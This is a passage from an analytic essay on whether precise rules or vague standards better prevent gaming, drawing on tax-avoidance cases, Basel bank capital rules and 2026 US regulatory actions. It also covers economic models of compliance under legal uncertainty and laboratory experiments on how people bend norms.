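Rules also interact. Among n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 rules make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which a drafter might have missed a loophole. Most pairs are harmless, since a rule about breeding cattle is unlikely to affect one about ships, but the formula leaves out schemes that combine three or more rules.

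Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate choice from whether it is a rule or a standard. A legislature can enact a short tax rule, but Weisbach argues that the rule won't stay short. The pilots' age limit could stay short because pilots can't avoid turning sixty, but taxpayers can avoid a tax rule by changing their arrangements, for example by forming a partnership. Kaplow is right if people's conduct is fixed, as his comparison assumes. When people change their conduct in response to the law, the choice between a rule and a standard affects how much detail the law needs.

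A drafter might keep a rule short by making it cover too much. Congress could tax every partner who takes out property that someone else contributed, however many years have passed. That would end the mixing bowl, but it would also tax honest partnerships. People can exploit an over-inclusive tax rule too. If it treats more exchanges as sales, people whose property has fallen in value can claim their losses early. Weisbach's standard keeps the 990 transactions rare only if judges apply it as people expect, and each decision gives advisers another precedent to study.

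Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, accepted that slightly under-inclusive tax rules can become "grotesquely so". He wrote that the government has a first-mover disadvantage because taxpayers design their transactions after seeing its rules. If the government moved second, it could write rules to increase its own revenue, and people would avoid useful transactions for fear of the rules to come. Levmore therefore imagined a "double blind" rule, under which neither side could adapt to the other. The government would decide how long people must hold an asset to qualify for a lower tax rate, announce only that the period was between three months and five years, and reveal the exact length after the tax year ended.

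An investor who wanted certainty could wait the full five years as a safe harbour, but one who had to sell after two years to pay a hospital bill would be gambling. Levmore didn't press the idea very hard. He suggested that if hiding the rule seems worse than publishing it, perhaps people's adaptations to published rules are "annoying but not terribly inefficient". This is a fair challenge to Weisbach. When Ann and Ben use their partnership, each still ends up with the property they want, and the waste is mainly legal fees and years of inconvenience. But the lost revenue also matters, because other people have to make it up.

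### A patch on a patch

In the early 1990s two American companies, Compaq and IES, exploited the American tax credit for foreign taxes paid. Suppose some foreign shares are about to pay a dividend of $10 million, and the foreign government will withhold $1.5 million of it. A company buys the shares just before the dividend, receives $8.5 million in cash, and immediately sells the shares for $8.5 million less than it paid. Before American tax, it has broken even. On its tax return it reports $10 million in dividends and a loss of $8.5 million, which it sets against gains on other sales. At a 35 per cent rate, the extra $1.5 million of income costs it $525,000 in tax. But it also claims a credit for the $1.5 million withheld, so it gains $975,000 overall. The seller is typically an investor who couldn't have used the credit.

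Congress responded with section 901(k) of the tax code, which generally denies the credit to anyone who holds the shares for less than 16 days around the time of the dividend. According to Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, taxpayers then did much the same with interest and royalties, and Congress had to add section 901(l). He concludes that Congress cannot anticipate how taxpayers will react even when the substitution is this simple. But section 901(l) covers income other than dividends in general terms, and Congress could have written section 901(k) that broadly, so the episode supports wider rules as much as it supports standards.

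Avi-Yonah also describes a scheme by the accounting firm KPMG that shows how rules can interact. When a company buys back shares, American law treats the payment as either a sale price or a dividend, depending on whether the shareholder's stake has really fallen. For example, a foreign company holds shares in the Swiss bank UBS that cost it $50 million. An American company with a large gain to shelter from tax acquires an option on the foreign company's own shares. UBS then buys back the foreign company's stake, and at the same time the American company buys $50 million of UBS shares.

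Because of the option, the law treated the foreign company as if its stake had not shrunk, so the buyback counted as a dividend. That left the $50 million the foreign company had paid for its shares unused for tax purposes. Another rule moved this cost to the American company, whose UBS shares now counted as having cost $100 million. The American company could sell them for $50 million and claim a $50 million loss that nobody had suffered. The ownership test, the treatment of options and the transfer of unused cost each had a sensible purpose. Avi-Yonah argues that Congress could have prevented the scheme by repealing the test for buybacks, which by then hardly ever produced a taxable dividend.

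By one estimate, the American tax code has more than a million words, and its regulations have over four million more. Closing loopholes explains only part of the code's length. Congress also uses the code to subsidise and regulate things that have little to do with revenue, and it rarely deletes old sections. A company with foreign income may have to check five overlapping regimes, which Congress enacted between 1921 and 2017.

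### Whether length measures complexity

Cauble (2018), in *Superficial Proxies for Simplicity in Tax Law*, argues that word counts are poor measures of a tax law's complexity and that trying to reduce them can make the law harder to use. Politicians rely on such counts when they point out that the American tax code has more words than the Bible. Cauble imagines a tax form with one line for the tax owed and one instruction, to work out the amount and write it down. Anyone who tried to fill it in honestly would have to read the tax code. She also cites another scholar's example of a code with a separate section for every possible dollar amount of income. It would have millions of sections, but people would only need to find their own.

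Drafters often save words by referring to another section instead of repeating it. One provision on corporate shareholdings uses an ownership test from elsewhere, replaces 50 per cent with 5 per cent in two places, and adds another change that applies only where the test otherwise wouldn't have applied. Writing out the amended test would have taken more words, but people could have read it straight through.

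Cauble's main example concerns partnerships. Suppose Ann contributes land that cost $60,000 and is worth $100,000, and Ben contributes $100,000 in cash. The land falls to $90,000 and the partnership sells it. Ann's real gain is $35,000, which is the $40,000 gain from before the partnership minus half of the later $10,000 fall. Ben has lost the other $5,000. But the partnership's gain over the land's original cost is only $30,000. The "traditional method" assigns all $30,000 to Ann and no loss to Ben. The "remedial method" gives Ann a gain of $35,000 and Ben a loss of $5,000, as they would probably expect, but it takes more words to describe in the regulations. Partnerships may choose between these methods and a third. Cauble considers offering this choice the worst outcome, because the regulations are long and people still have to compare methods that give surprising results.

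Cauble wants lawmakers to measure the cost to taxpayers of planning a transaction, reporting it and facing an audit, though she doesn't say that length is irrelevant. Kaplow counts costs in a similar way. On that measure, the one-sentence standard for mixing bowls may not be simpler than the seven-year rule. It is easier to draft, but the shipowner with a real joint venture has to pay someone to predict what a court will call a swap. The objection doesn't defeat Weisbach's argument, which concerns how many transactions somebody has to analyse in advance, not the number of words. It is a stronger objection to Avi-Yonah's claim that countries with a general anti-abuse standard have much shorter tax laws, because that claim leaves open whether the shorter laws are easier to follow.

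### Bank capital from Basel I to Basel III

A well-known criticism of banking regulation also cites page counts. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from different countries, agreed its first common capital standard in 1988. A bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets, after multiplying each asset by one of five risk weights ranging from zero to 100 per cent. It needed $8 of capital for an ordinary $100 company loan, weighted at 100 per cent, and $4 for a $100 home mortgage weighted at 50 per cent. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* explains that the standard was partly meant to stop countries from competing to weaken their requirements.

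Categories this broad were easy to game. A loan to a sound company and a loan to a shaky one both needed $8 of capital, so a bank could sell the sound loan, keep the shaky one and take more risk with the same capital. The committee responded by making the weights more sensitive to risk. In 1996 it let banks use their own models to measure the risks of trading, and in 2004 Basel II extended this to loans. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a paper by two Bank of England officials, puts the first accord at 30 pages, Basel II at 347 and Basel III, the response to the financial crisis, at 616.

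The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it adds Basel II and its amendments to the new material and includes requirements on liquidity and leverage. The paper's better measure is the number of quantities a large bank's models have to estimate, which could reach several million. A bank might estimate its loan risks from only 20 or 30 years of data. Haldane (2013), in *Self-Regulation's Last Stand?*, counted more than 200,000 risk weights under Basel II, compared with five under Basel I. Cauble's objection hardly applies here, since somebody has to estimate each weight and a supervisor ought to check it.

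Haldane described the change in bank capital rules as a move from simple rules to "complex self-regulatory discretion". A bank that models its own risks helps to decide how much capital it needs. Although the rulebook had grown very detailed, in practice much of the requirement depended on judgement, as it would under a standard. But the bank, rather than an adjudicator, exercised that judgement.

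### Testing and gaming a simple ratio

Haldane and Madouros compared this system with a leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets and ignores their risk. They examined about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios had averaged 1.2 percentage points lower, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. An even simpler measure, the stock market value of a bank's equity divided by its total assets, explained about ten times as much as the Basel ratio did.

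The result reversed for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations. One is that complicated measures work better for banks with simple businesses, whose risks are easier to estimate. The other is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets because it required no more capital for risky assets than for safe ones.

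They tried to decide between the explanations by testing whether several indicators predicted failures among small banks better than one. When they fitted the models to samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than each indicator used alone. With samples of 1,000, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This is good evidence against over-elaborate forecasting, but it doesn't show whether the leverage requirement had changed what banks bought. Few countries outside North America imposed such a requirement before the crisis, so most of the large foreign banks had no reason to game it. The leverage ratio predicted their failures, but it may not have kept doing so once regulators began to enforce a minimum.

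Using both ratios limits this problem. Suppose a bank with $100 billion in assets must hold capital equal to at least 3 per cent of its total assets and 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If its risk-weighted assets are $25 billion, the first requirement is $3 billion and the second is $2 billion, so it needs $3 billion. It can exchange safe assets for risky ones without raising capital until its risk-weighted assets reach $37.5 billion. Beyond that point, the risk-weighted requirement is higher, and the bank needs more capital. Under a leverage ratio alone, it could continue exchanging safe assets for risky ones without ever needing more. Basel III has both kinds of requirement, which makes it longer than a rule with only one but harder to game.

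A bank can also improve a simple ratio by shrinking its assets for the day on which it reports them. To prevent this kind of window-dressing, American regulators made national banks submit "call reports" on surprise dates from 1869. The banks knew the requirements but not the date, much as under Levmore's double-blind rule, and an honest bank was little harmed by not knowing the date.

José De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found the case for simple rules persuasive. Haldane was less hostile to Basel III than his paper suggests. In American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane*, he called it "a real improvement over Basel II" in some respects and praised its definition of capital. Earlier rules had let banks count many instruments besides shareholders' equity, and investors lost confidence in these during the crisis. Kotowski and colleagues' model of bank capital had left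 out this kind of avoidance. Basel III closed the loophole by simplifying the definition of capital to concentrate on common equity.

### Capital reform in late 2026

American regulators have not yet finished adopting Basel III. A 2023 proposal would have raised the affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent, and a 2024 revision reduced the increase to 9 per cent for the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). In March 2026 three agencies rescinded the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026), which the Federal Reserve expected to lower some banks' requirements modestly (东方财富网, *美联储将很快敲定巴塞尔协议资本方案 华尔街迎来重大胜利*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed should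 finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The vote is set for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed the last part of Basel III until January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. In December 2025 the Bank also lowered its benchmark for the banking system's core capital from about 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

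The Fed's stress test estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession, and the Fed sets part of the bank's capital requirement accordingly. On 30 September the Federal Reserve Board (2026) adopted changes to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. The Fed will now invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and average the results over two years. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the changes passed by six votes to one. While the Fed kept details of its models private, banks had to choose their assets without knowing exactly how the test would score them. Disclosure helps banks plan and lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also helps banks find assets whose risks the models underestimate.

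## Whether legal uncertainty deters aggressive avoidance

A bank that doesn't know how the Fed's models will score an asset may hold extra capital to be safe. Or it may decide that extra capital isn't worth the cost, because it could fail the test anyway. People who favor using vague laws against gaming usually assume the cautious response. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, argued that uncertainty gives people reasons for both responses. They developed the mathematics in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), and in a 1986 article.

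In a simple version of their model, a firm chooses how much care to take, x, and each unit costs it 1. For a tax planner, care might mean the savings given up by choosing a more cautious scheme. If a court later decides that the law required more care, the firm pays a fixed sanction, D. With p(x) as the chance of that, the firm chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·D

Suppose D is 10. A firm that knows the law requires 5 units takes exactly 5, since taking less would bring the sanction and taking more would gain it nothing.

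Now suppose the firm knows only that the required level follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 5, with a standard deviation of s. Extra care reduces the chance of liability, which is a reason to go beyond 5. But no amount of care makes the firm completely safe, and a careless firm has some chance of escaping, which are reasons to take less. The two pulls balance where a little more care would cost exactly as much as it saved in expected sanctions:

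x = 5 + s·√(2 ln(D/(s√(2π))))

The firm also has to compare the cost of this choice with the cost of taking no care at all.

| s | Care at the balance point | Chance of liability there | Total cost there | Total cost with no care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0% | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 5% | 7.14 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 7.35 | 12% | 8.55 | 9.94 |
| 3.9 | 5.83 | 42% | 9.99 | 9.00 |

At s = 1 the firm takes about 6.7 units of care, more than it would under a clear law. At s = 3.9 the balance point costs about 10.0, while taking no care costs only 9.0 because there is a one-in-ten chance that the court will require none. The firm therefore takes no care. The switch happens when s is a little above 3, where the firm drops from more than 7 units of care to none.

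### When the sanction varies with harm

Courts often make the sanction depend on the harm, which changes these results. Suppose x units of care leave an expected harm of (10 − x)²/10. The socially best level of care is then 5 units, because a further unit would cost more than the harm it prevented. If firms that fall short must pay for all the harm they cause, a firm will take about 5.5 units of care at s = 1, almost exactly 5 at s = 2, and about 4.6 at s = 3.

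If the firm pays only for the extra harm caused by falling short of the required level, it takes only 4 units of care at s = 1. Calfee and Craswell show that under this type of sanction, uncertainty always leads to too little care. A firm that narrowly misses the requirement pays almost nothing, so it has no reason to leave a safety margin. A tax authority that collects only the unpaid tax, with interest, creates a similar incentive.

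Economists usually advise dividing the sanction by the chance of punishment, so that an offender who faces a one-in-two chance pays double. In the example with s = 1, doubling the sanction based on extra harm brings the firm back to 5 units. Doubling the sanction based on all the harm would push the firm even further above 5, so the court should instead reduce that payment to about two-thirds of the harm.

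### Care and compliance

These comparisons require knowing the best level of care. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects that nobody knows that level for much of the law, especially tax law. He asks instead how likely a person's position is to be lawful. When he reran Craswell and Calfee's original simulations with this question in mind, most of the ambiguity disappeared, and greater certainty generally led to greater compliance.

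In the table, too, the firm takes more care when s rises from 1 to 2, but its chance of having obeyed the law falls from 95 to 88 per cent. A regulator who wants less of some harmful activity might welcome that change, but one who wants people to stay within the law would not.

Uncertainty also raises the firm's costs. Under an uncertain law that requires 5 units on average, the firm bears a cost of 7.14, slightly more than the 7 it would bear under a clear law requiring 7 units. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. If they are right, companies' dislike of vague standards isn't good evidence that the standards make them behave better.

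### Cliffs and slopes

Weisbach's argument for uncertainty in tax law is based partly on where people bunch. He contrasts a two-year cut-off with an uncertain standard centred on two years. Suppose that investors save $10,000 if the law treats them as long-term holders, and that delaying a sale by w months costs an investor $100 × w². Under the cut-off, anyone who would otherwise have sold up to ten months before the two-year mark waits until then. An investor who would have sold after 15 months waits nine more, at a cost of $8,100.

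Suppose that, under the standard, the chance of favourable treatment rises steadily from zero at 12 months to certainty at 36. Each extra month is then worth about $417, so nearly everyone in that range waits about two months, at a cost of about $430 each. Under the cut-off, by contrast, even some investors who would have sold well before the date wait until it. If investors' preferred selling dates are spread evenly, both laws cause the same total amount of waiting, but it costs less than a third as much under the standard because one long delay costs more than several short ones.

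Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, find the same smoothing effect in accident law. When everyone knows the standard of care, people take exactly the care it requires, even if care is much easier for some than for others. When they are unsure of the standard, those who find care easier take more. People may also guess what the law requires from their own circumstances. A driver who finds it easy to drive carefully will assume that others do too, and that courts expect a lot. This helps prevent accidents, because the people who expect the strictest standard are those who can most easily meet it. It seems less useful against tax avoidance, where an adviser whose clients all use aggressive schemes may conclude that courts will regard such schemes as normal.

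But a law can phase in a tax benefit gradually without being uncertain. Congress could grant one twenty-fourth of the tax saving for each month an investor holds an asset beyond the first year. An investor who cared only about average results would have the same incentives as under the standard, and two people who sold after 20 months would pay the same tax. Pakistan similarly smoothed its tax notches by changing the schedule. The argument for vagueness is stronger where the law can't easily apply by degrees, as when a court has to decide whether a partnership was really a swap.

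### Audits and legal opinions

In the basic model, every firm that falls short pays a sanction. Suppose instead that the firm has only a 60 per cent chance of being audited. If it knows that the law requires 5 units, it still complies, because ignoring the law would cost it 6 on average. If the law is vague, with s = 1, taking care would cost about 6.9, including the remaining risk of a sanction, so the firm takes none. Tax authorities audit far fewer than 60 per cent of returns, so this loss of deterrence is a serious problem in practice. Raskolnikov recommends multiplying sanctions to make up for offences that go undetected, but not to make up for uncertainty about the law.

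Taxpayers can also protect themselves by buying a professional's opinion. In the United States, someone who reasonably relied on one can often avoid a penalty and pay only the tax and interest, although some anti-abuse standards carry penalties that no opinion removes. Suppose an opinion costs 0.5 and halves the sanction to 5. At s = 1, a firm that still took care would reduce its care from 6.7 to 6.2 units. Taking no care would cost 5.5 in total, less than the firm paid before. The main remaining restraint is that lawyers might refuse to sign an opinion for a firm that had taken no care.

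Lawyers sometimes refuse to endorse a transaction because the law is uncertain, and their refusal can stop it. In 2016 the law firm Latham & Watkins would not give a favourable tax opinion on Energy Transfer's $33 billion merger with Williams, and a Delaware court let Energy Transfer withdraw, though the company also had other reasons to want to get out of the merger.

But Raskolnikov expects advice to become more permissive over time. Lawyers interpreting a new vague test tend to settle on a shared reading, which makes the law seem more certain than it is. Clients then press them to approve slightly less cautious positions, and each approval becomes the starting point for the next. He suggests that a regulator can resist this by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it remains unclear.

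American regulators tried both standards and rules on companies that move their legal home abroad to reduce tax. A 2004 law against the practice exempted companies with "substantial business activities" in the new country. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first issued a list of factors with examples and a safe harbour, then a list of factors with no explanation. After ten years, they adopted a rule that required 25 per cent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country.

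### Honest conduct and fair notice

The extra 1.7 units of care at s = 1 are beneficial if firms are abandoning tax shelters, but harmful if they are forgoing useful investments, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The model also assumes that people care only about average costs. A shopkeeper who would be ruined by a sanction of 10 might fear it as much as a large company fears a sanction of 20, and would then take about 7 units of care. A company whose shareholders own many other businesses has less reason to be so cautious. Vague laws may therefore restrain small firms more than the large ones that can afford aggressive planning. People without advisers are further disadvantaged because they may not know that a law is uncertain or how a court is likely to read it.

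Precise laws can also deter legitimate transactions. When the Treasury proposed detailed rules on corporate spin-offs, in which a company gives its shareholders a subsidiary's shares, commentators warned that the rules might discourage ordinary restructurings. They objected to the rules' breadth and complexity, not vagueness, and the Treasury withdrew the proposals, as Crowe's *IRS Withdraws Proposed Corporate Spinoff Regulations* reports.

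The American constitution limits how uncertain a legislature may make the law through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which ended Montana's rule that drivers keep to a reasonable speed. The doctrine requires fair notice but not precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Holmes rejected a vagueness objection to criminal antitrust law, reasoning that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating how a jury will judge a matter of degree.

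Courts tolerate more vagueness in a law when people can plan. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. It held that economic regulation may be vaguer than other laws because businesses can study it in advance and ask officials what it means. The Court also treats civil penalties more leniently than criminal ones, and accepts that requiring knowledge or intent can make a vague law fairer. A civil anti-avoidance standard aimed at deliberate schemes is therefore fairly safe from constitutional challenge.

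Precedent doesn't always make a vague law clear. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as too vague the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of each crime and decide how risky it was, and the Court had tried several times in under a decade to explain how to do this.

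In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* (2010), the legal scholar Ofer Raban questions whether bright lines are always more predictable. He argues that a lawyer may find a precise rule easy to apply while its results surprise the people it governs. Most people don't read statutes, and they expect the law to follow ordinary ideas of fairness and normal practice. A word such as "reasonable" may match those expectations better than a technical rule would. The claimants in *Locke*, who filed on December 31, lost under a precise deadline. A law requiring them to file "within a reasonable time after the year's work" would probably have protected them.

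If Raban is right, a standard can be clearer than a rule for honest people and less clear for planners, who do read statutes. That would be ideal for preventing gaming, but it requires shared expectations about the conduct in question. People may have firm views on how soon a tenant should report a leak, though few have any view on when a fund should recognise a gain on shares it has exchanged.

### The Treasury's warnings in 2026

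The US Treasury has recently been using uncertainty against exchanges like the following one. Suppose an investor owns technology shares that cost $200,000 and are now worth $1 million. She would like to own shares in small industrial companies instead, but if she sold, she would owe tax on an $800,000 gain. Section 351 of the tax code generally lets people exchange property, without immediate tax, for shares in a company they control alone or with other contributors. So she and other investors exchange their shares for shares in a new exchange-traded fund (ETF), which trade on a stock market.

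A bank then gives the fund $1 million of industrial shares in return for fund shares. Soon afterwards the bank returns those fund shares and receives the technology shares. Another provision generally exempts the fund from tax on this step. The investor now has a stake in industrial companies and owes no tax until she sells it. Economically, this is much like Ann and Ben's mixing bowl, with an ETF in place of the partnership.

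A bright-line rule already restricts the first step. A contributed portfolio usually qualifies only if no single issuer makes up more than 25 per cent of it and the five largest issuers make up no more than half. *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investors have used section 351 to start more than 100 ETFs since 2021, with over $20 billion in assets at launch.

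By February the Treasury was discussing a response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Takes Aim at Booming ETF Move That's Slashing Tax Bills* (2026). In June the fund industry's trade body asked for formal guidance, according to Mondaq. On 21 July, officials told a Wall Street tax seminar that these conversions and several other products might be abusive, but announced no new guidance. The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly warned about strategies that were "too good to be true". TaxProf Blog's *Treasury Raises Concerns About Tax-Aware Investment Products* cites a report that the officials' remarks caused one investment manager's shares to fall 7 per cent.

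On 28 September the IRS took more formal action. In a revenue ruling, which sets out how it applies the law to a given set of facts, it treated a prearranged swap like the investor's as a taxable exchange with the bank. In an accompanying notice, it listed other suspect strategies and said future guidance could apply retroactively. It promised to respect "conventional, long-established tax planning" and expressed no view on investors who contribute shares that the fund really means to keep. *AQR’s $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the notice changed no existing rule. According to Law360's *Novel ETF Strategies Were Marketed, Treasury Official Says*, an official later said the guidance responded to a marketed transaction that existing anti-abuse rules didn't squarely cover.

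The ruling relies on open-ended judicial doctrines, such as the principle that substance matters more than form. Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, considers the government's position strong on the ruling's simplified facts but much weaker in marginal cases, because other precedents call for a close look at each case. He expects that planners may change the timing of the steps and avoid formal commitments. In the model's terms, planners would take a little more care, but some of that care might exist only on paper. For example, waiting four months before making the same swap changes a fund's risk of liability more than the result.

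No published study appears to have measured whether the warnings deterred anyone. The fall in one manager's share price reflects investors' expectations of its profits. Hedgeweek's *AQR’s tax-efficient hedge fund strategy faces US Treasury scrutiny* reports that demand remains strong for funds like AQR's $7.6 billion Delphi Plus, which uses derivatives to produce tax losses. But it bases this on Delphi Plus more than doubling in size between January and September, almost entirely before the notice. Some of that growth may have followed the July remarks, but nobody knows how fast the fund would have grown without them.

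Advisers have not told clients to avoid Section 351 exchanges. Swedroe (2026), in *New IRS Guidance Raises the Stakes for Section 351 ETF Exchange Strategies*, tells investors to ask fund sponsors harder questions rather than stay out or wait for more guidance. He also describes research by Longview Research Partners on more than 100 past launches, which found large differences in how sponsors had carried them out. Researchers could use those launches as a baseline for measuring how much of the contributed portfolio new funds replace in their first months. They would need to follow the funds for longer, however, because a fall in early swaps could mean only that sponsors had learned to wait.

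## What experiments show about obeying vague and precise norms

Researchers have also used surveys and laboratory games to test how volunteers respond to vague and precise norms.

The most direct test is to give some people a rule and others a standard, and compare how many comply. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found that the two had similar effects when participants had no information about social norms. But when the law was ambiguous, people relied mainly on what others did, and they chose strategically whom to compare themselves with. For example, a landlord unsure what counts as "reasonable" notice can compare himself with a considerate landlord or with one who enters without notice.

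In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) asked participants to edit a document. The instructions were either detailed or general, and mentioned good faith, monitoring, both or neither. The researchers expected detailed instructions that mentioned monitoring to secure compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected detailed instructions that appealed to good faith to guide people and strengthen their commitment.

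Detailed instructions led to better editing than a vague standard did. The task probably explains much of this, since someone told only to edit a document well may not know whether to correct commas or rewrite paragraphs. The result is good evidence that guidance helps people who want to do a job properly, but weaker evidence about people who know what the law requires and would prefer not to comply.

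Norms can also stop people from looking for information. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024), in *Norms as Obligations*, ran an online experiment in which participants divided money with someone else. Some payoffs were hidden, but participants could reveal them. Without a norm, they treated this information as important, but when given a norm, they followed it without looking, whatever it required. This fits Shiffrin's concern that instructions can replace thinking about what we owe each other. But the experiment compared having a norm with having none, so it doesn't show that a vague norm would have made people look.

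### Reading a norm in one's own favour

In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) had 1,620 Americans move a circle past a traffic light on a screen. Each player started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second until the circle crossed a finish line. Players read that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green" and knew that nobody would punish them for breaking it. For some players the light went from red to green after 12 seconds. For others it turned yellow after nine seconds and green after 12, so moving as soon as it turned yellow saved three points, or 15 pence.

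Among people who played without seeing anyone else's move, 58 per cent waited for green when there was no yellow light, and 39 per cent did when there was one. The share who moved on red stayed the same. So about a third of the people who would otherwise have obeyed moved on yellow instead, for 15 pence. Most of them were apparently unwilling to break the rule outright but willing to bend it if they had an excuse.

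A bad example could also serve as an excuse. With no yellow light, compliance again fell to 39 per cent when players saw someone else move after nine seconds. Combining the yellow light with this example did not lower compliance further, which suggests that the same sort of person was swayed by either excuse. Seeing someone wait for green raised compliance only slightly, to 64 per cent. In a follow-up study, another 1,606 people judged how acceptable each move was and guessed how many players had made it. The yellow light made them disapprove less of moving early, while bad examples made them expect more violations.

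The rule was precise, since a yellow light isn't green. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people use a pretext than of how they respond to a real standard. If the instructions had told players to wait "a reasonable time", some cautious players might have waited longer than 12 seconds, but they had no reason to in this game.

Economists had already found this kind of behaviour in games with no rule to bend. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had people choose either $5 each for themselves and a stranger or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's payoffs were hidden, but participants could reveal them for free. Nearly half didn't look, which let them take the $6 without knowing whether it hurt the stranger. Haisley and Weber (2010) found that people were also more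 selfish when the other person's payoff depended on unknown odds instead of known ones, apparently because they could tell themselves that the odds were good.

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, applied research on self-serving bias to the choice between rules and standards. In the experiments he describes, people playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same facts about a lawsuit, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side. Economists had generally expected people who dislike risk to stay well within a vague law. Korobkin points out that most drivers will think their own speed is reasonable, so a standard may discourage both honest conduct and misconduct less than economists predicted. A standard should also lead to more lawsuits, because each side will tend to overestimate its chance of winning.

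Adjudicators also have a bias, hindsight bias, which leads people who know that something happened to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. A judge who knows that a driver hit a cyclist may find it hard to accept that the driver's speed had looked safe. A numerical limit leaves less room for this bias. Korobkin therefore expects courts to apply standards too broadly, though less so where a standard refers to trade practice or community norms, which are less malleable than reasonableness. If he is right about both biases, people act on a lenient reading of a standard and courts later judge them by a strict one. The strict reading would do little to deter people, because they don't foresee it when they act.

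Precise rules also affect people's sense of what is acceptable. Korobkin imagines a law that forbids noise above 100 decibels at night. An inconsiderate man, like Holmes's bad man, will play his stereo at 99 decibels beside his neighbour's window. But a considerate man may also infer that 99 decibels is neighbourly, so the rule's failure to cover noise just below the limit does more harm. The rule can also improve behaviour, since someone who wants to be a good neighbour may turn his music down from 110 decibels once he knows what people expect. Korobkin doesn't claim to know which effect is generally larger, and he concludes that neither rules nor standards are better overall.

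He also describes a drawback of clarity that affects bargaining more than obedience. People tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. A sleeper with a clear right to quiet may therefore ask too much to let a party go ahead, while one who isn't sure of winning in court may settle for less.

### Uncertain penalties

Someone can know exactly what the law forbids without knowing the chance of being caught or the size of the fine. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Baker, Harel and Kugler tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk being caught and fined. The researchers paid them according to two rounds chosen at random.

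In one version, the chance of being caught was 10 per cent and the fine was 60 shekels. In another, the fine was the same but the chance was either 5 or 15 per cent, and in a third, the chance was 10 per cent but the fine was either 50 or 70 shekels. Sometimes the students knew that the two possibilities were equally likely, and sometimes they did not know the odds. The average fine was 6 shekels in every case (counting unknown odds as even), so taking the money was worth 24 shekels on average. Baker and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about either the chance or the size of the fine increases deterrence. Participants in a later laboratory game about speeding also committed fewer violations when they were unsure how the rules would be enforced.

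These results do not support vague laws, because the students knew which choice was the violation and so had no norm to interpret in their own favour. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) compared uncertainty about enforcement with uncertainty about what the law prohibits, using several hundred students in Israel and the United States. A $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $500 if there is an even chance that the authorities will miss a clear violation, or if they are sure to notice the conduct but there is an even chance that a court will find it lawful. Economists usually treat such probabilities as interchangeable. In a hypothetical scenario with the same expected sanction, however, participants were less willing to comply when the uncertainty came from the law's content.

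Part of the reason seems to be that people learn from a clear law that an act is wrong, even when the authorities rarely enforce it. A vague law has less of this effect, because people can believe they are obeying it. The students only reported what they would do, but their answers are consistent with the results of the traffic-light game, where players gave up real money by waiting.

### Uncertain benefits

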